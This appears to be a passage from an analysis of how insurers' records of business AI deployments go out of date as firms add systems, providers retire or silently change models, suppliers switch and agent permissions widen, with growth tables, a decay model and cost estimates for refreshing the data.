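The detailed records for those 380 firms would describe their deployments on the day someone recorded them. The records go stale, or lose accuracy, as deployments change afterward. Suppose an insurer records firm B's use of HelpDesk in January. By December, B may have bought a second AI system to check invoices (a new deployment) or raised HelpDesk's limit for automatic refunds from $50 to $500 (a widened permission). P1 may have replaced the model behind HelpDesk (a changed version), or S may have moved HelpDesk from P1 to P2 (a changed supplier). B would know about the changes it made itself but might never hear about those made by P1 or S, so even an honest form from B could miss them.

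### New deployments

No public series counts AI deployments, so an analyst has to estimate their growth from other figures. *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (Ramp, 2025) gives the share of businesses that were paying for AI a year before Kharazian's latest figure. In *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, Tedeschi (2026) measures payments to nearly 20,000 businesses whose main product, like supplier S's, depends on AI. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) takes Anthropic's revenue from its filing to go public.

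| What grew | Change | Doubling time at that rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that pay for any AI | 44.8% to 56.8%, October 2025 to October 2026 | 35 months | Ramp, Kharazian |
| Payments to the median AI business | Up 41% in the year to November 2026 | 24 months | Tedeschi |
| Businesses that use AI, by the old Census question | Up 68% in the year to September 2025 | 16 months | Allen |
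| Payments to all AI businesses | Up 103% in the year to November 2026 | 12 months | Tedeschi |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year | 3.3 months | Nolan |

The first row probably understates the growth in deployments, because a bank that adds its twentieth AI system still counts as one business. The last row probably overstates that growth, because a company whose programmers run a coding agent all day instead of for an hour can multiply its bill without adding a deployment. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold while the share of Ramp's businesses that pay Anthropic roughly tripled, so much of the increase in revenue must have come from customers spending more.

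Revenue can also understate growth in usage when prices fall. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. According to Kharazian, the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in the latest month, while AI spending rose 1.65% in October. If both figures describe the same usage, the number of tokens used grew about 29%. But some of the price drop may come from customers choosing cheaper models.

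Growth rates also change quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so its doubling time rose from 2.3 months to 5.4. Within companies, growth can shift between departments. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. An insurer that surveyed its policyholders in June could have missed many chatbots like HelpDesk.

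### Retired and replaced versions

Providers publish the dates when they will stop serving each model. On Anthropic's own platforms, requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A database entry that names a retired model must therefore be wrong, unless the deployment has stopped working. The table combines Anthropic's retirement schedule with OpenAI's and measures each model's life from the date in its name.

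| Model | Date in its name | Retirement date | Life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |

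If a model is available for 14 months, a database entry made halfway through that period can stay accurate for at most seven months. Notice periods are less dependable than retirement dates. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but gave three months' notice for GPT-4o.

Retirement dates also depend on which company hosts the model. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude on its Bedrock service. Microsoft will keep GPT-5 on its cloud until February 5, 2027, eight weeks longer than OpenAI will, according to a partly AI-generated answer on Microsoft's support site. An insurer that applied OpenAI's date to every GPT-5 user would mark entries for Microsoft's customers as outdated while they were still correct.

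Retiring a model can itself cause losses. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation service Make warned customers that any automation still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. An insurer can foresee this accumulation of losses two months ahead, unlike one caused by an outage. Make told customers to replace Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's page now recommends Sonnet 5.5, so an insurer can't tell from the retirement which model a customer moved to.

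Many customers change models well before they have to. New versions come out often. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol came out seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases. Ramp has also heard from businesses that set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of expensive models, and changing a default can switch every employee to a different model at once.

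*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. The share of existing deployments that changed models may be much lower, because rapid growth brings in a lot of new revenue. At the past year's average rate, revenue multiplies by about 3.5 in six months, so about 71% of current revenue would be growth over that period. The other 29% equals total spending six months earlier. Since less than 20% of current revenue comes from older models, at least 30% of that earlier spending must have moved to newer models or stopped. This suggests that the database's version field has a half-life of about a year at most, although the figure mainly reflects the biggest spenders.

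### Models that change behind an unchanged name

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, each a model served by one of ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" and asked for a single token in reply, along with the model's log probabilities, which are its scores for the most likely tokens. These scores vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages of 24 requests before and after each point in time and reported only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal variation.

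The study found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, half of all endpoints would change within about ten months. But 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The OpenAI data cover only 6.9 endpoint-years, so they are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. Anthropic was not among the ten providers studied.

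No provider confirmed a specific change. Two didn't reply to the researchers and two declined to share details, although one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The method can detect a single step of further training and can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the 37 changes may have made no practical difference to customers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that detects changes to a model using only the text of its answers. The test doesn't need log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter return. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

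Researchers monitored 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. That rate equals about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, though the sample is small and the period short. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On January 29, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer's software would still have requested the old name, so an insurer looking for users of the new model would have missed that customer.

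Large providers can also change a model's behavior by accident. According to the same paper, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Hourly monitoring with the newer test would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, but some providers have made such tests harder to run. The test sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to the minimum, and Anthropic's newest models reject that setting. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test more expensive.

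### Changed suppliers

Customers can switch providers easily. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as minimal.

The share of businesses in Ramp's data that pay Anthropic rose from 14.3% to 44.8% in the year to October 2026. If the businesses were the same in both years, at least 30.5% of them pay Anthropic now but didn't a year ago. That is more than half of the businesses that pay for AI, so a year-old list of providers would leave out Anthropic for most of them. The share that pay SpaceXAI, the newest entrant, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October alone.

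Many businesses seem to have added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI, whose share also rose, from 35.8% to 40.6%. Kharazian reported last winter in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both companies, up from 8% a year earlier. By October 2026, at least 28.6% did. Kharazian offers two explanations. Different teams may prefer different models, in which case an old entry that lists only OpenAI is still right but incomplete. Or businesses may be trying out a second provider before choosing one, in which case many of those entries will soon be wrong.

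Market shares don't show how many database entries are already wrong, because a share could stay steady while equal numbers of customers join and leave. They also don't show changes inside products, such as a supplier replacing the model it uses. No public data series tracks how often suppliers like S do this, although one replacement could change the records of 500 policyholders.

### Widened permissions

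Public evidence on permissions mostly covers which tools are available, not what companies let their agents do. In Stein's data, the number of public MCP servers that can make payments doubled about every two and a half months, though many may be unused. Providers are also making it easier to give agents more access. In September 2026, OpenAI released a public beta of an interface for building agents that lets customers connect their own tools and MCP servers, according to the Latvian version of its release notes, *Laidiena piezīmes*.

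Usage data suggest the opposite. Stevens takes the weekend dip in AI use as a sign that people still direct most of it, and that dip has deepened. Sunday's share of businesses' weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. An even spread across the week would give Sunday 14.3%.

That is good evidence against a general shift to unsupervised work, but weaker evidence about permissions. Even if total usage only doubled over the period, Sunday usage rose by about 29%. Permissions can also widen without any increase in tokens, as when B raises HelpDesk's refund limit. Measuring how often this happens would require checking the same deployments twice, which no public study seems to have done.

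### A simple model

Suppose the number of deployments doubles every *D* months and half of all recorded entries become wrong within *H* months. If a list was complete and correct when someone made it, the share of today's deployments it describes correctly after *t* months is

2^(−*t*/*D*) × 2^(−*t*/*H*)

The first factor is the share of today's deployments that already existed when the list was made. The second is the share of their entries that are still right. If, for illustration, *D* = 6 and *H* = 9, then after a year 25% of current deployments were there when the list was made, and about 40% of their entries are still right. The list therefore describes only about 10% of current deployments correctly. Keeping that share above 80% would require refreshing the list about every five weeks.

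| Assumed rates | Correct after a year | Refresh needed to stay above 80% | Average with annual refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: *D* = 6, *H* = 9 | 10% | Every 5 weeks | 39% |
| Growth like Anthropic's revenue: *D* = 3.3, *H* = 9 | 3% | Every 3 weeks | 28% |
| Growth like payments to AI businesses: *D* = 12, *H* = 9 | 20% | Every 7 weeks | 50% |
| Growth like the number of paying businesses: *D* = 35, *H* = 9 | 31% | Every 10 weeks | 59% |
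| The same growth, but only the provider's name matters: *D* = 35, *H* = 36 | 63% | Every 25 weeks | 80% |

The illustrative growth rate is near the fast end of the measured rates. If the number of businesses that use AI doubles every 35 months, total deployments can double every six months only if the average number per business doubles about every seven months. That may have happened in customer support this summer, but nobody has measured it for businesses in general. The nine-month half-life is close to the ten months implied by the first monitoring study and consistent with the limit of about a year derived from Anthropic's revenue. The 36 months in the last row is a guess.

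The model assumes that the rates stay constant, that no deployment ends, and that all deployments matter equally. It also counts an entry as wrong if any field is wrong. That is too strict for an outage at P1, because an insurer can find P1's customers without knowing which version they use. After a faulty update, however, the insurer needs to know the version. An insurer could therefore use a year-old database with some confidence after an outage, but hardly at all after a faulty update.

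If each field changes independently, the rates add up, so 1/*H* is the sum of the reciprocals of the fields' half-lives, where *H* is the time until half of all entries have at least one error. With half-lives of 12 months for versions and 36 months each for suppliers and permissions, *H* would be 7.2 months.

Buildings change much more slowly. A warehouse keeps its address, and its owner rarely replaces the frame or the roof. If 2% of the entries in a property database became wrong each year and the number of buildings grew by 1%, the database would describe 97% of buildings correctly after a year. Policyholders usually update their information at annual renewal, which is often enough for property. When a building does change, the owner has normally ordered the work and can report it.

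For AI, the accuracy of exposure data also depends on when policies renew. Under the illustrative rates, if every policy renewed on January 1, the share of deployments correctly recorded would fall from 100% to 10% over the year. If renewals were spread evenly, the share would stay at about 39%.

### The cost of keeping records current

Keeping the data fresh by asking policyholders more often quickly becomes expensive. Suppose an insurer has 5,000 policyholders, and its form takes each of them two hours at $75 an hour. One round would cost $750,000, and a round every five weeks would cost $7.8 million a year.

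Automatic feeds are the cheapest way to track versions. OpenAI provides each model's shutdown date in machine-readable form, and Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and API key. An insurer could also monitor 200 endpoints every hour for about $100 a year in queries, although someone would have to investigate the alarms. A feed from supplier S would be even more useful, because one update about HelpDesk would correct the records of every customer that uses it.

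These feeds help less when deployments grow faster. Under the illustrative rates, keeping every old entry correct would raise the share of deployments recorded correctly after a year only from 10% to 25%, because the other 75% would be new. If deployments grow only as fast as the number of paying businesses, the same feeds would raise the share from 31% to 79%.

Finding new deployments requires a different kind of feed, such as a monthly list of newly installed apps from each policyholder's directory. The list would also record many cases where permissions were widened. Software could produce it at little cost, but some policyholders would object to sending their insurer so much information.

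Event-triggered updates require less work from policyholders, who only have to act when something changes, but they miss changes that nobody announces or notices. A policy could require B to report any new agent that can move money, or to forward S's notice that it is adding P2 as a subprocessor. When a provider announces a model's retirement, the insurer can flag every entry that names the model and ask those policyholders what will replace it. Expiring access can also trigger an update. Since September, administrators have been able to set a maximum lifetime for OpenAI's API keys, so a company could confirm an agent's permissions each time it issues a new key.

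An insurer gets the best return on questionnaires by refreshing its largest accumulations first. If 250 of the 5,000 policyholders account for 80% of the value at stake, asking those 250 every month and the rest once a year would cost about $1.2 million, compared with $9 million for asking everyone every month. Under the illustrative rates, the insurer's records would be correct for about 81% of the value on average, up from 39% with annual forms alone. The monthly list should also include products that many small policyholders share, and the insurer has to review it regularly because a small accumulation in June may be large by October.

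Sampling costs less but would correct few entries. Interviewing 200 randomly chosen policyholders every quarter would cost $120,000 a year and show the insurer how stale the other entries are, so it could replace the illustrative rates with its own. For example, if 63% of six-month-old entries are still right, the half-life is nine months. With a sample of 200 entries, the margin of error on that 63% is about seven percentage points either way.

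An insurer can easily update an old exposure figure by projecting growth forward, but the estimate depends on the growth rate it uses. If the recorded exposure to P1 was $10 million an hour six months ago and deployments double every six months, the insurer would estimate $20 million an hour today. The measured growth rates give estimates from $11 million to $35 million an hour.

Businesses' plans may help narrow that range. In early 2025, about 9% of US firms expected to be using AI six months later, and that forecast proved accurate, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In late 2025, more than 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, TechInformed reports. Forecasts were worse in 2023, when businesses expected the share using AI to rise by more than a quarter in six months, but it rose by only 14%. An insurer could ask about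 the next six months on its form and adjust its total accordingly. That would improve its estimate of how much it could lose if P1 failed, but the insurer still wouldn't know which policyholders to warn.
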